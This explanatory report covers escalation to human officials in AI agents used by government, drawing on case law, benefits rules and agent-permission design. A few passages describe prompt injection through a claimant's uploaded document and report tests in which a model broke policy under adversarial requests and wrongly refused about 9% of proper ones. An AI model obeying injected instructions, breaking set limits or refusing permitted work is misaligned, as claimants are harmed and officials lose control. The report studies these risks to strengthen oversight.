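# Escalation to human officials in the design of AI agents for government

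## What is an AI agent in government, and what does it mean to escalate a decision?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps towards a goal and acts through software tools, for example by changing a record or sending a letter. Government agencies have started to test agents in public services, and a few already run them for the public. Some government actions do real damage when they are wrong, such as stopping a payment or letting a licence lapse. The common design therefore gives the agent bounded autonomy, which means it chooses its own steps within limits the agency sets in advance. It escalates the remaining cases, which means it stops before acting and leaves the decision to an official.

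The word "agent" has no settled definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for any organisation that deploys agents, notes this and instead describes features that agents commonly share: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compares its members' policies, reserves "AI agent" for a system of that kind in its explainer *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*. It uses "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that split up a task and work on it for long periods with little supervision. Most questions about escalation arise even with a single agent.

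### Programs, scores, chatbots and agents

Governments used software to make decisions about people long before AI agents existed. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts these systems by what each type allows officials and citizens to do, such as inspect or contest a decision.

The oldest type is the rule-based program, in which people write the decision rules in code. Examples are Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS, which determine eligibility for public benefits. When such a program fails, it is usually because someone coded a rule wrongly. In principle a person can trace the fault, though thousands of interacting rules can be too many for anyone to follow.

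A risk score comes from rules that a computer has learned from past records. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania rates families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Its statistical model is simple enough for auditors to see which facts raise a score, which more complex models do not allow. Both kinds of model produce only a number, and someone else has to decide what to do with it.

A chatbot such as the UK's GOV.UK Chat produces text but does not change records or stop payments. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions about government services, on matters from tax to visas. Bad answers can still hurt people who rely on them. New York City's MyCity chatbot, for example, wrongly suggested to business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

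An agent usually runs the same sort of language model in a loop, with access to tools. The model picks a step, calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next step. For a benefit renewal, the agent might fetch the claimant's file, compare the stated income with a tax record, find that a payslip is missing, write to the claimant, and renew the benefit once the payslip arrives.

This changes what an overseer has to check. Overseeing a score or a chatbot means checking whether one output is right. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent means checking whether the limits on a whole process are suitable, and watching and intervening while it runs. They add that responsibility becomes less tied to distinct moments of decision, which makes it harder to say who caused a given outcome. Escalation is one way to restore such a moment, by having a particular official decide a particular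 case. It is especially useful because, according to them, no existing evaluation captures how well agents do administrative work, so an agency cannot easily predict which tasks will go wrong.

### An invented benefits office

Suppose a benefits office handles 10,000 renewals a month and has an AI agent review each one first. The agent may renew a benefit when nothing has changed and ask claimants for missing documents, but it may not reduce or end a benefit. These permissions mark the policy boundary, the limit that law and agency rules set on what the agent may do alone.

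The boundary rules out more than it first seems to. If a claimant's income has fallen and the benefit should rise, the agent cannot simply renew it, because something has changed. If a claimant never answers a request for documents, the next step might be to end the benefit, which the agent also cannot do.

In an average month, the agent settles 8,200 renewals alone and escalates 1,800, which five officials share. Together the officials have 600 hours of review time a month and spend 15 minutes on each case, so the escalated cases take 450 hours. Approving all 10,000 renewals at the same pace would take 2,500 hours, more than four times what they have. The office therefore cannot have an official review every decision without hiring more people or spending much less than 15 minutes on each case.

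Some of the 8,200 cases may have needed an official. Such a case is called a missed escalation, and normally none of the five officials sees it.

### Action space and autonomy

An agent can be limited in its action space or in its autonomy, which IMDA treats separately. Action space is the set of actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow, so an agent that can only read a database has a smaller action space than one that can also write to it. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to reach the goal, such as whether it must follow a written procedure or may use its own judgement.

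An agent's freedom to choose its own steps can vary separately from its power to change things. One agent might search any file in any order but be unable to alter one, while another might be able to alter files but need a person's approval at each step. In the benefits office, the agency could give the agent no tool for ending a benefit, or it could provide the tool and instruct the agent not to use it. Only the first choice shrinks the action space, and IMDA prefers such limits because an agent cannot use a tool it does not have. The distinction matters most for "computer use" agents, which operate a screen and browser as a person would. A computer use agent with a caseworker's login can do whatever the caseworker can, including end a benefit.

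Autonomy also depends on how closely people are involved. IMDA describes four levels, drawing on work at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. The right-hand column applies them to the invented office.

| Level | When a person must approve | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action | An official approves each file search, letter and renewal |
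| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment; the person can also take over at any time | The agent reads files alone, but an official approves every renewal |
| Agent operates, human approves | Only critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount | The agent renews unchanged cases; an official decides the rest |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though someone may audit the actions later | The agent settles all 10,000 cases, and officials check a sample afterwards |

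At the first three levels, a human is "in the loop", since a person must approve at least some actions before the agent takes them. At the fourth, the person is "on the loop", able to watch and step in. The invented office works at the third level.

An agency can choose different levels for different tasks. IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, sorted its own IT support requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent works out the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the last 10%, such as security changes. This is one company's account of its own help desk, where most mistakes are easy to reverse.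 Wrongly stopping someone's benefit is harder to reverse, because paying the arrears later does not undo a missed rent payment.

### Escalation, monitoring, appeal and review

Suppose the agent compares a claimant's file with a tax record and finds a jump in income. The increase might come from a new job or from one month of overtime. The agent concludes that the benefit should end.

When the agent escalates a decision, it sends the case to an accountable official and leaves the payment unchanged until that official acts. The accountable official is the named person who has legal authority for the decision and must be able to explain and defend it.

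Monitoring reverses the default, since the agent continues unless a supervisor watching its activity halts it. It offers no protection while the supervisor is looking elsewhere. IMDA warns that agents work so fast that supervisors struggle to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm.

To appeal, a claimant has to notice the decision, understand it and object, probably after payments have stopped. Auditors review decisions after they have taken effect. They may well find a pattern that no single claimant could see, but they help only the people whose cases they select, unless the agency then reviews the rest.

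An agency needs these other checks as well, because escalation works only if the agent, or the rules around it, flags the cases that need a person. When a case is not flagged, no official receives it, and the agency can discover the mistake only through monitoring, a later review or a complaint.

Officials in the United States disagree about keeping a human in the loop. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that the department no longer had the resources to do so. Rojas wants agents to "do the work, and then report back to us", with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks they run on. In the terms used here, he would replace escalation with a small action space, monitoring and later review. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at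 Customs and Border Protection, argued at the same event for keeping humans in the loop. These are two officials' opinions, not agency policy, but Rojas's argument uses the same arithmetic as the invented office example, with fewer staff.

"Escalation" also has a customer-service meaning, which can mislead. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, uses an agent to answer travellers. *TSA uses AI agent to respond to 100,000 traveler conversations per month* (Robles, 2026) reports a claim by the software company Salesforce that the technology has resolved 96% of inquiries without human escalation. For a help line, a low escalation rate is usually good, as long as the answers are right. For benefit decisions, it means very little. The invented office could cut its escalations from 1,800 to 400 just by changing the escalation threshold, which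 is the value, condition or level of uncertainty at which a case must go to an official. Its rate would look better, but more claimants who needed an official would not get one.

### Agents in use by late 2026

Figures on government AI overstate how far agents have spread. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) finds AI in at least one area of government in 35 of 36 countries, but that count includes every type of AI system. It also reports a growing number of pilots with little potential to scale. In June 2026, Rystrøm and colleagues still described agentic systems as in their infancy.

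The best-documented working case is Ukraine's Diia.AI, an assistant on the state's online services portal, built on Google's Gemini model. Its first complete service was issuing income certificates. A person asks for one in the chat, and it arrives in their account. In May 2026 the government added the assistant to its mobile app, where it issues residency certificates for adults and children and sends people a payment link when they receive a traffic fine (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, *Diia.AI on mobile*, 2026). The ministry called this an open beta test.

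User numbers are large, but published counts of completed actions are much smaller. By March 2026, more than 200,000 people had used the portal assistant, but it had produced just over 6,000 certificates, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*. Most people seem to have been asking questions. The ministry later said that 3 million people used the app's agent in its first month, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026). None of these counts measures how often the agent got something wrong.

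Diia.AI also takes only modest actions on its own. It produces certificates but leaves people to pay their own fines. *Diia.AI* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, describes how the assistant helps people report war damage or other damage to a home. It explains how to upload photographs and guides them through an application, which then goes to a commission, so the agent does not decide who gets the money.

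Ukraine's government wants to go further. In June 2026 the ministry presented a plan for AI to award payments and services to citizens without any application, according to the Ukrainian news report *Держава більше не чекатиме заяв* (2026) ("The state will no longer wait for applications"). Published sources indicate that the British project for an agent that guides jobseekers through government processes is also still a plan. *Anthropic to build Claude-powered AI assistant for GOV.UK* (Tarre, 2026) reported in January that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had won the contest to build and pilot it. Estonia has long had a government chatbot, Bürokratt, and is rebuilding it so that it can fetch information from public databases and, eventually, direct other agencies' agents.

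World Economic Forum (2026) rates half of 70 government functions as having high or medium readiness for agents, with appointment management and document validation among the strongest. Like plans, these ratings concern where agents could work and do not show how many agencies use them.

Nearly all of these systems face the public. *We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents* (Parazzoli and Monge, 2026) calls them "citizen agents", go-betweens for people and the state. The agent in the invented office works inside the agency and settles cases on its behalf. Escalation matters most for this kind of agent, and public documentation of it is scarcest. The closest thing to a survey of practice is the OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), an interview study that covers companies as well as government bodies. According to a Korean-language summary, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입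 현황* (2026), none of the 25 organisations interviewed said that it let agents act without restriction, and they usually required human approval for irreversible actions such as payments or deleting data. However, the researchers had approached 74 organisations, and those with loose controls may have been less willing to take part.

The OECD now has a Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, whose members come from governments in different parts of the world. It sits under the OECD's Working Party of Senior Digital Government Officials, and its task is to work out what governing with AI agents should look like in practice. In *Governing with agentic AI* (September 2026), the group writes that agents could be of real value to public services, but that their abilities are growing faster than the arrangements governments need to keep them safe and trustworthy. The members say this shared problem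 brought them together more than any formal mandate did. They do not expect one answer to fit every country, because laws, administrative traditions and technical capacities differ.

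## Which decisions must be left to an official?

A public agency has less freedom than a company to choose who or what carries out its tasks, because its power over people comes from legislation, which usually gives that power to a particular office. Some decisions therefore have to go to an official even when an AI agent would get them right, though countries disagree about which ones.

### Why agencies cannot simply hand decisions over

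The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a dispute over a tax debt, shows how decision-making authority is normally passed down to officials. Australian law lets the Commissioner of Taxation cancel interest on unpaid tax. No commissioner could handle every request, so the Commissioner delegated the power to a Deputy Commissioner, and an officer in the Hobart tax office had authority to use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name. If a step in such a delegation is missing, the resulting decision may be invalid. In Britain, by contrast, officials have been able to decide in a minister's name without formal delegation since the *Carltona* case of 1943, because the minister still answers to Parliament for the result.

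An AI agent fits neither arrangement, because it holds no office and Parliament cannot question it. An agency that wants an AI agent to decide alone needs either a law that treats the agent's output as the agency's decision or a good argument that the agent only carries out what an official has already decided.

That argument is harder to make when the law gives officials a choice. Officials with discretion may follow a policy, but if they refuse to consider exceptions, they "fetter" their discretion and act unlawfully. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the ministry had a policy of refusing investment grants for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, but on the basis that a ministry with such a policy must listen to anyone with something new to say.

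A program that applied the £25 threshold to every application would fail that test. A language model might do better, since it could read the company's letter and weigh the argument, but its decision would still not count as the minister's, and Parliament gave the choice to the minister. Wherever the law leaves a choice, an agency needs a way to send unusual cases to a person.

Agencies also owe people reasons, above all when they take something away. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York could not stop a person's welfare payments without first holding a hearing. The court also required the decision maker to state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind them. A language model can write fluent reasons for almost any outcome, but those reasons may not match what produced the outcome. An official who signs them without checking them has not explained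 the decision either.

### *Pintarich*: when is a letter a decision?

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$335,000 was interest. He asked the office to cancel all the interest. An officer in Hobart spoke to him and his accountant, then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The officer never read the resulting letter, in which the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a sum that included interest up to that date.

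Pintarich showed the letter to a bank, borrowed money and paid on time. The officer had meant only to arrange payment of the tax while the office considered whether to cancel the interest. In May 2016 the tax office cancelled only a small part of the interest. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the letter had already cancelled nearly all of it and that the office could not decide the matter twice.

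Pintarich lost at trial because the judge found no sign of the deliberation that a decision requires, as AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) recounts. On appeal, all three judges agreed that the letter naturally read the way he had read it. Two of them still ruled against him, holding that nobody had decided to cancel the interest because no official had reached a conclusion about it. In their view, a decision generally requires a mental process that ends in a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

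The third judge, Duncan Kerr, thought the expectation of a human mental process was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Kerr would have asked whether the letter came out of the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. Otherwise, Kerr warned, an agency could disown a letter by pointing to a gap between what its officer meant and what its computer sent. The majority expected such cases to be rare, but Kerr doubted it, given how much agencies now mix human and automated work.

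*Pintarich* is weaker authority on AI agents than it may look, because a person had meant one thing, a template produced another, and no law had authorised the template system to decide anything. But the majority's reasoning creates a problem for an agency that runs an agent without clear legal authority. Suppose the agent in the invented benefits office writes to a claimant to confirm a renewal, and the office later wants the money back. The office could argue that nobody decided to renew. If the agent instead refused the renewal without authority, the claimant might be no better off, because a reviewing court may find that there is no decision to review.

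### Where different laws draw the line

Legislatures can settle the matter by authorising computers to decide. Kerr pointed out that an Australian law on business names already does so, and the country's social security legislation has a similar clause. Germany adopted a general rule in 2017, in section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act. An authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the law leaves no discretion or margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is the room an authority has to judge whether a vague term applies, such as whether a person is "suitable" for a licence.

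Most German benefits fall under a separate, more loosely worded social code, which permits full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. German tax law takes a similar approach to automated assessments. The benefits authority must also take account of relevant facts that a claimant reports and the automatic process would miss.

Finland's constitution makes civil servants responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts, which was hard to reconcile with decisions that no civil servant had made. In 2023, Finland amended its Administrative Procedure Act to allow an automated decision if nothing in the case calls for individual consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. People must write the decision rules in advance, so an agency cannot let a model decide cases by rules it has learned itself. The agency must also formally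 approve the procedure before using it, which makes officials responsible for the rules even if none of them sees a given case.

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases the requirement for a human decision on how much harm a system could do. An agency fills in a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. The likely effects are brief and reversible at level I and permanent at level IV. Systems at levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The level applies to the whole system, so an agency that handles easy renewals and disputed terminations in one system has to assess them together.

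US federal agencies work under memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects, for instance on someone's access to government services. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of that category. Using AI to decide whether someone remains eligible for a benefit counts as high-impact unless an official explains in writing why a particular use does not meet the definition.

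Agencies may still automate a high-impact decision if they test the system beforehand, assess its effects, monitor it, and arrange human oversight that suits the use. Someone must sign to accept the risk. Where practicable, the system also needs a fail-safe that limits serious harm. In the benefits office, the fail-safe could keep payments at the current rate whenever the agent breaks down. People affected must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and agencies may use their existing appeals process for this. Limited pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

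Langevin (2026) notes in *Who Governs Government AI?* that the 2024 memorandum required agencies to let people opt out of some AI decisions, while M-25-21, which replaced it, relies on remedies afterwards. Langevin also expects protection to be uneven, because small agencies may lack the staff to build the same protections as large ones. M-25-21 doesn't cover programs that only follow rules written by people. Finland, by contrast, allows only these programs to decide alone.

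The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and they must stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. These rules do not require a person to approve each decision.

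Article 14 does not apply to these systems yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed it to 2 December 2027. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now runs to August 2028, when the last main set of duties begins.

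### A rule about who may decide

American food benefits have a stricter and much older rule. The federal government funds most of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, and the states run it. States must use "merit staff", public employees hired under civil-service rules, to interview applicants, determine eligibility and benefit amounts, and make any change that could affect either. The Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Nonmerit Personnel in SNAP Administration* (2024), guidance from the federal agency in charge, explains why the agency is cautious. When states used contractors for this work, too many people handled each case and many of the contractors did not know the programme well enough. The federal government lost a lot of money, and many households suffered.

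The rule was written with people in mind, but it also limits software. The Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) lists how states already use automation. In Georgia, a bot fills in renewal forms for some households that have sent all their documents electronically. It flags anything that does not match the existing file, and then a merit worker reviews the case and renews the benefit. Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico automate more of the process for reports that households file between renewals. Software processes a report without a worker if the household reports no change, but a merit worker gets the report if it is incomplete or shows a change.

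These bots mostly follow fixed rules. A state that wants to use AI needs federal approval first. It must explain how the system would affect the duties of merit staff, how it would limit bias, and how someone could audit an individual action when a claimant appeals.

The merit-staff rule still applies, but it is under pressure. In March 2025 the federal personnel office advised that states could choose their own staffing methods unless another law required a particular one. The Food and Nutrition Service's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), a May memo, told states that the service was still working out how this advice fits with the SNAP statute. Meanwhile, states can apply to run trials in which staff outside the merit system certify benefits.

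Congress may loosen the rule further. The House passed a farm bill on 30 April 2026 by 224 votes to 200. According to APHSA's *2026 Proposed Farm Bill* (2026), a summary by the association of state human services agencies, the bill would let non-merit staff certify benefits in certain cases, such as when a state's payment error rate is 6% or higher. The national rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025 (Blake, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*), so a state with an average error rate would qualify. The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) opposes the change as a step towards privatisation.

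The Senate Agriculture Committee's later, negotiated *Farm, Food, and National Security Act of 2026* (2026) contains a section called "Staffing flexibility demonstration project", which suggests a trial rather than a general permission. Neither this version nor the earlier one had become law by early December 2026. Both concern who may be hired, and letting a contractor certify a benefit would not by itself let an AI agent do so.

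### When a person is involved in name only

Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision is solely automated if no person took any real part in it. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would normally need such a law to fully automate these decisions.

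In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to escape the "solely" condition by having someone click "approve". The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's reading, the person refused would have had little protection at either company.

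The UK has put a similar idea into law. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. One factor is how far the decision was based on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. When a significant decision is solely automated, the agency must tell the person about it, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The Act also narrowed the general restriction on such decisions, which now applies mainly to those that use sensitive data, such as health records. Decisions about disability benefits would often use such data.

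### Three hard cases

An agent renews the benefit of a claimant whose income and household are the same as last year. Germany's social code would probably allow this. Canada would too, if the system were at level I or II. Under SNAP rules, a merit worker would have to approve the renewal, so the invented office could not let its agent settle 8,200 cases alone.

Finland's answer depends on how the agent works. A written rule could compare two income figures from official registers and renew if they match. If a language model reads a payslip and concludes that nothing important has changed, the model has made a judgement that no one wrote down in advance. An agency could try to limit the model to extracting the figure and leave the decision to a written rule, but the result would still depend on the model reading the payslip correctly.

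**A refusal for missing papers.** The office asks a claimant for a payslip, the deadline passes, and the rules require the office to end the benefit. This can take more judgment than the renewal, because the letter may have gone to an old address, the claimant may have been in hospital, or the employer may have sent a different document that proves the same thing. SNAP guidance does not let non-merit staff decide whether a household has sent everything the case needs. They may only pass on what a merit worker has already found missing.

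Under the German social code, an official would have to step in as soon as the claimant reported something relevant that the automatic process could not take into account. In Finland, an agency could automate some refusals, but the claimant must be able to ask for a free reconsideration by a person. Neither rule would help much if the claimant never received the letter and so reported nothing. The invented office is therefore right not to let its agent end benefits, even where the law might permit it.

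Texas automates a narrow adverse step in food benefits cases. Its software compares state death records and Social Security data with the benefits file. If they match exactly and the person reported dead is the household's only member, the software sends a notice of adverse action to the household's address. This step requires no interpretation, but an error in the official records could still cause a living person to lose their food benefits.

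Suppose a model rates each claimant's risk of fraud, and an official stops the payment whenever the score is high. Section 35a does not apply, because it covers only full automation and a person signs every decision. The arrangement also seems to satisfy, at least formally, the merit-staff rule and Canada's requirement that a human make the final decision. Even the majority in *Pintarich* might accept this, since an official did reach a conclusion.

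The other rules would apply to this use of a score. Under M-25-21, the score is a principal basis for the decision, whoever signs it. Under the *SCHUFA* ruling, the score could itself be the decision, and a British court could well find no meaningful human involvement. An official who follows the score without ever considering an exception may also be fettering their discretion.

These rules suit the problem better but are harder to apply. An official who always agrees with the score may be ignoring the file, or the score may be right, and the signatures look the same in both cases. Much depends on whether the official has the time, information and authority to disagree, and studies of nominal review give little reason to assume this.

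Blake reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have bought AI that flags possible problems in SNAP cases. A flag that only prompts a second look is less worrying than a score that stops a payment, but it still matters what the second look involves. Most states with error rates of at least 6% will eventually have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of benefit costs, so they have a reason to demand more proof from anyone the system flags. Blake quotes a finance executive who warns that stricter checks could cut spending by making benefits harder to get, even for people who qualify. An official may then close a case over missing documents that were requested only because of the flag.

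### Should agents be free to say yes?

Many designers would like a simple rule under which the agent may grant but only an official may refuse. The case for it is strong when the law requires a grant to any claimant who meets every condition, because the official then has no discretion to fetter. A claimant who gets what they asked for also has little use for reasons. Under German law, an authority that grants a request generally need not give any, provided the decision does not affect anyone else's rights.

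Delay also does harm. If the officials in the invented office had to approve every renewal, they would have 3.6 minutes for each. Some claimants would wait longer for money that nobody disputes, and the difficult cases would get less attention. The officials' approval could easily become nominal.

The main objection is that a decision may only look favourable. A claimant whose rent has gone up may be entitled to more, in which case renewing the old amount underpays them. If the claimant's income has risen unnoticed, renewal creates an overpayment, and the office may demand the money back after the claimant has spent it. Pintarich, too, received a letter that looked like good news. Renewing at the wrong rate can also be an example of a risk listed in M-25-21, that a system "silently declines to take an action".

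Escalation also raises a problem of fairness between claimants. People with steady jobs and tidy records get an answer in minutes, while those with irregular work, several addresses or foreign documents wait for an official, although many are just as entitled. This is a reason to give officials enough time for the escalated cases, but not a good reason to slow down everyone else.

On balance, the case for automation is stronger when the law authorises it, the conditions require no interpretation, and the facts come from reliable records. It is weaker when a language model has to decide whether the facts meet the conditions. In either case, a claimant should be able to reach an official quickly if the renewal is wrong, without first proving that it was a "refusal".

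### Cases to escalate whatever the agent's confidence

The laws differ too much for one list to be valid everywhere. A cautious designer could still start with the groups below, then check each against local law.

| What the case involves | Why it goes to an official | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| A choice that the law leaves open | The choice belongs to the office named in the law | Deciding whether a claimant had a good excuse for replying late |
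| Refusing, reducing or ending a benefit | The harm may be hard to undo, and someone must be able to defend the reasons | A claimant has not answered a request for a payslip |
| A relevant fact that the written rules do not cover | The agency must be willing to consider an exception | A claimant explains that a jump in income was a one-off payment of old wages |
| A step that the law reserves for certain staff | Nobody else has the power to take it | Renewing a food benefit under SNAP rules |
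| A request for human review | The claimant may have a right to it | A claimant disputes the amount after an automatic renewal |

These decisions must go to an official however confident the agent is. If it is 99% sure that a claimant had no good excuse, the case still goes to an official, because being right would not give the agent the authority to decide. Designers can use a confidence threshold to send additional cases to officials, but they must not use one to let the agent make any of these decisions.

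This also limits how far the office can cut its workload. Suppose 1,500 of the 1,800 escalated cases fall into these groups. They need 375 hours of officials' time each month, however good the agent becomes. For only the other 300 cases does escalation depend on how sure the agent is.

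## How is a policy turned into limits that an agent cannot exceed?

Of the 1,800 cases that the invented office escalates each month, 1,500 must go to an official however confident the agent is. To enforce this, someone has to turn the policy manual into checks that software runs whenever the agent tries to act. They have to list the agent's possible actions, find the legal authority for each one, decide whether to allow, forbid or escalate it, and put the checks where the agent cannot get around them.

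### From a written rule to a list of actions

The list should start from the agent's tools, because a manual written for caseworkers leaves out things nobody expected them to try. It also has to cover what the agent can do with each tool. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of policy-following in which every violation used a permitted tool. For example, an agent might be allowed to transfer money, but not more than $500. Similarly, if the benefits office's renewal tool let the agent type in an amount, the agent could use it to cut someone's benefit. A safer tool would accept only a case number and copy the existing amount.

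The designer then looks for the law or delegation that permits each action. If there is none, the agent may not take the action, however useful it would be. The table assumes that a law allows the invented office to renew unchanged benefits automatically.

| Action | Authority | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read a claimant's file and tax record | Data-sharing rule for renewals | Allow, for cases due this month |
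| Ask for a missing document | General power to request evidence | Allow, up to twice per case |
| Renew at the current amount | Law on automatic renewal | Allow, if nothing has changed |
| Raise, reduce or end a benefit | Power held by officials | Escalate |
| Change a claimant's bank details | None for this task | Forbid |
| Change its own rules or permissions | None | Forbid |

"Forbid" is stricter than "escalate": the agent must not take the action even if one of the five officials approves it.

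### Why a prompt is weaker than a permission

The easiest way to impose these limits is to write them in the prompt, the instructions that the language model reads before it starts. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. A prompt can guide the model but can't guarantee that it will follow the limits. The model reads its instructions as text, along with everything else in the case, and may misapply them. A claimant could also upload a document containing an instruction to treat their income as unchanged, an attack known as prompt injection.

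When a limit is set as a permission, the model can only ask to use a tool. A separate program checks the request against the rules and either runs the tool or refuses, so misleading the model does not change the rules. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), argues that such a program should check every tool call. It accepts that training models to follow instructions reduces bad requests, but recommends this training only as a first filter.

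Shang and colleagues tested how well a policy in the prompt keeps Claude Sonnet 5 from breaking rules. They gave it tasks in simulated business databases, and half were requests designed to make it break a rule. When the model had not seen the policy, it broke the rule in over 98% of those tasks. With the policy in its prompt, it still did so in 13% to 15% of them, and it refused about 9% of proper requests. The violation rates do not predict errors on ordinary renewals, because the requests were meant to cause violations. If the invented agent wrongly escalated 9% of its 8,200 routine renewals, officials would get 738 more cases. Those would take about 185 hours, and the officials have only 150 to spare.

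The researchers also trained a second language model to judge each proposed action. Violations fell to about 8% but did not stop, so a second model is not a hard limit. They note that an agency can use ordinary code instead when someone has encoded the rule and the necessary facts are available before the agent acts.

The effect of a prompt also varies between models. In *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues, 2026), two models drafted response plans for 200 real security incidents at a financial-sector organisation. Adding the same policy text made one model's plans much less compliant and had only a small effect on the other's. A fixed rule program then removed 466 actions that lacked the required approval, and kept every step in the plans that human analysts had also taken. Only two simple approval rules applied in practice, so the result is weak evidence about harder ones.

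According to Surapani and colleagues, a check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while a check at the database is harder to bypass but may receive only a valid login and a request. They recommend several layers of checks. The invented office could have one check in the agent's software, with access to the agent's reason for the renewal, and another at the benefits database, which blocks any change that the first has not approved.

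The check also needs facts that the agent may lack. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested models on 60 cases in which the agent could not see the facts that made an action a violation, and each model broke policy in 54 to 59 of them. Adding general rules to the prompt helped, but not consistently. Suppose a claimant has fled a violent partner and another database marks their new address as secret. An agent that cannot see the marker might post a letter to the old shared home, so the check on outgoing letters must itself look up the marker.

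### The invented office's rules

The office's rules might read as follows.

1. Refuse any action that no rule below permits.
2. Permit the agent to read the file and tax record for a case due this month.
3. Permit the agent to ask for a missing document, at most twice per case.
4. Permit the agent to renew at the current amount if all documents are in and the claimant's income and household match the facts on which the office last set that amount.
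5. Escalate if the claimant asks for a person, disputes the amount, or reports something that the form does not ask about.
6. Escalate if a fact needed for rule 4 is missing or contradictory.
7. Forbid the agent to renew if income or household has changed, and send the case to an official.
8. Forbid the agent to change bank details, these rules or its own permissions.
9. If rules conflict, a prohibition beats everything else, and an escalation beats a permission.

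Suppose a claimant's income and household are unchanged, but the claimant mentions in a letter that their rent has gone up. Rule 4 permits renewal and rule 5 requires escalation, so under rule 9 the case goes to an official.

Rule 9 matters more as the list grows. If someone later added a rule permitting automatic renewal for all pensioners, then without rule 9 a pensioner whose income had changed might get a different result depending on which rule the software read first. Rule 9 prevents this by ensuring that no new permission can weaken an old prohibition. The drawback is that staff who want to make an exception have to edit the prohibition itself instead of adding a permission. For a public agency this is probably good, because it makes such changes harder to miss.

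### Amazon's food-benefit pattern

In *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a similar design for SNAP renewals. It uses Cedar, an open-source language for writing permissions. One rule lets the agent approve a renewal if it detects no change in income and its confidence is at least 92%. Another forbids approval if income has changed, and in Cedar a prohibition always overrides a permission.

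This is a vendor's design for a product it sells, not evidence that the design works. The post reports no trial and no error rate, and it gives no reason for choosing 92%. As written, the design would also conflict with the merit-staff rules for SNAP.

The prohibition has no effect until someone adds another permission, because the existing one already excludes cases with changed income. The example also covers only income, so a renewal could go through after someone had left the household unless the agency wrote another rule.

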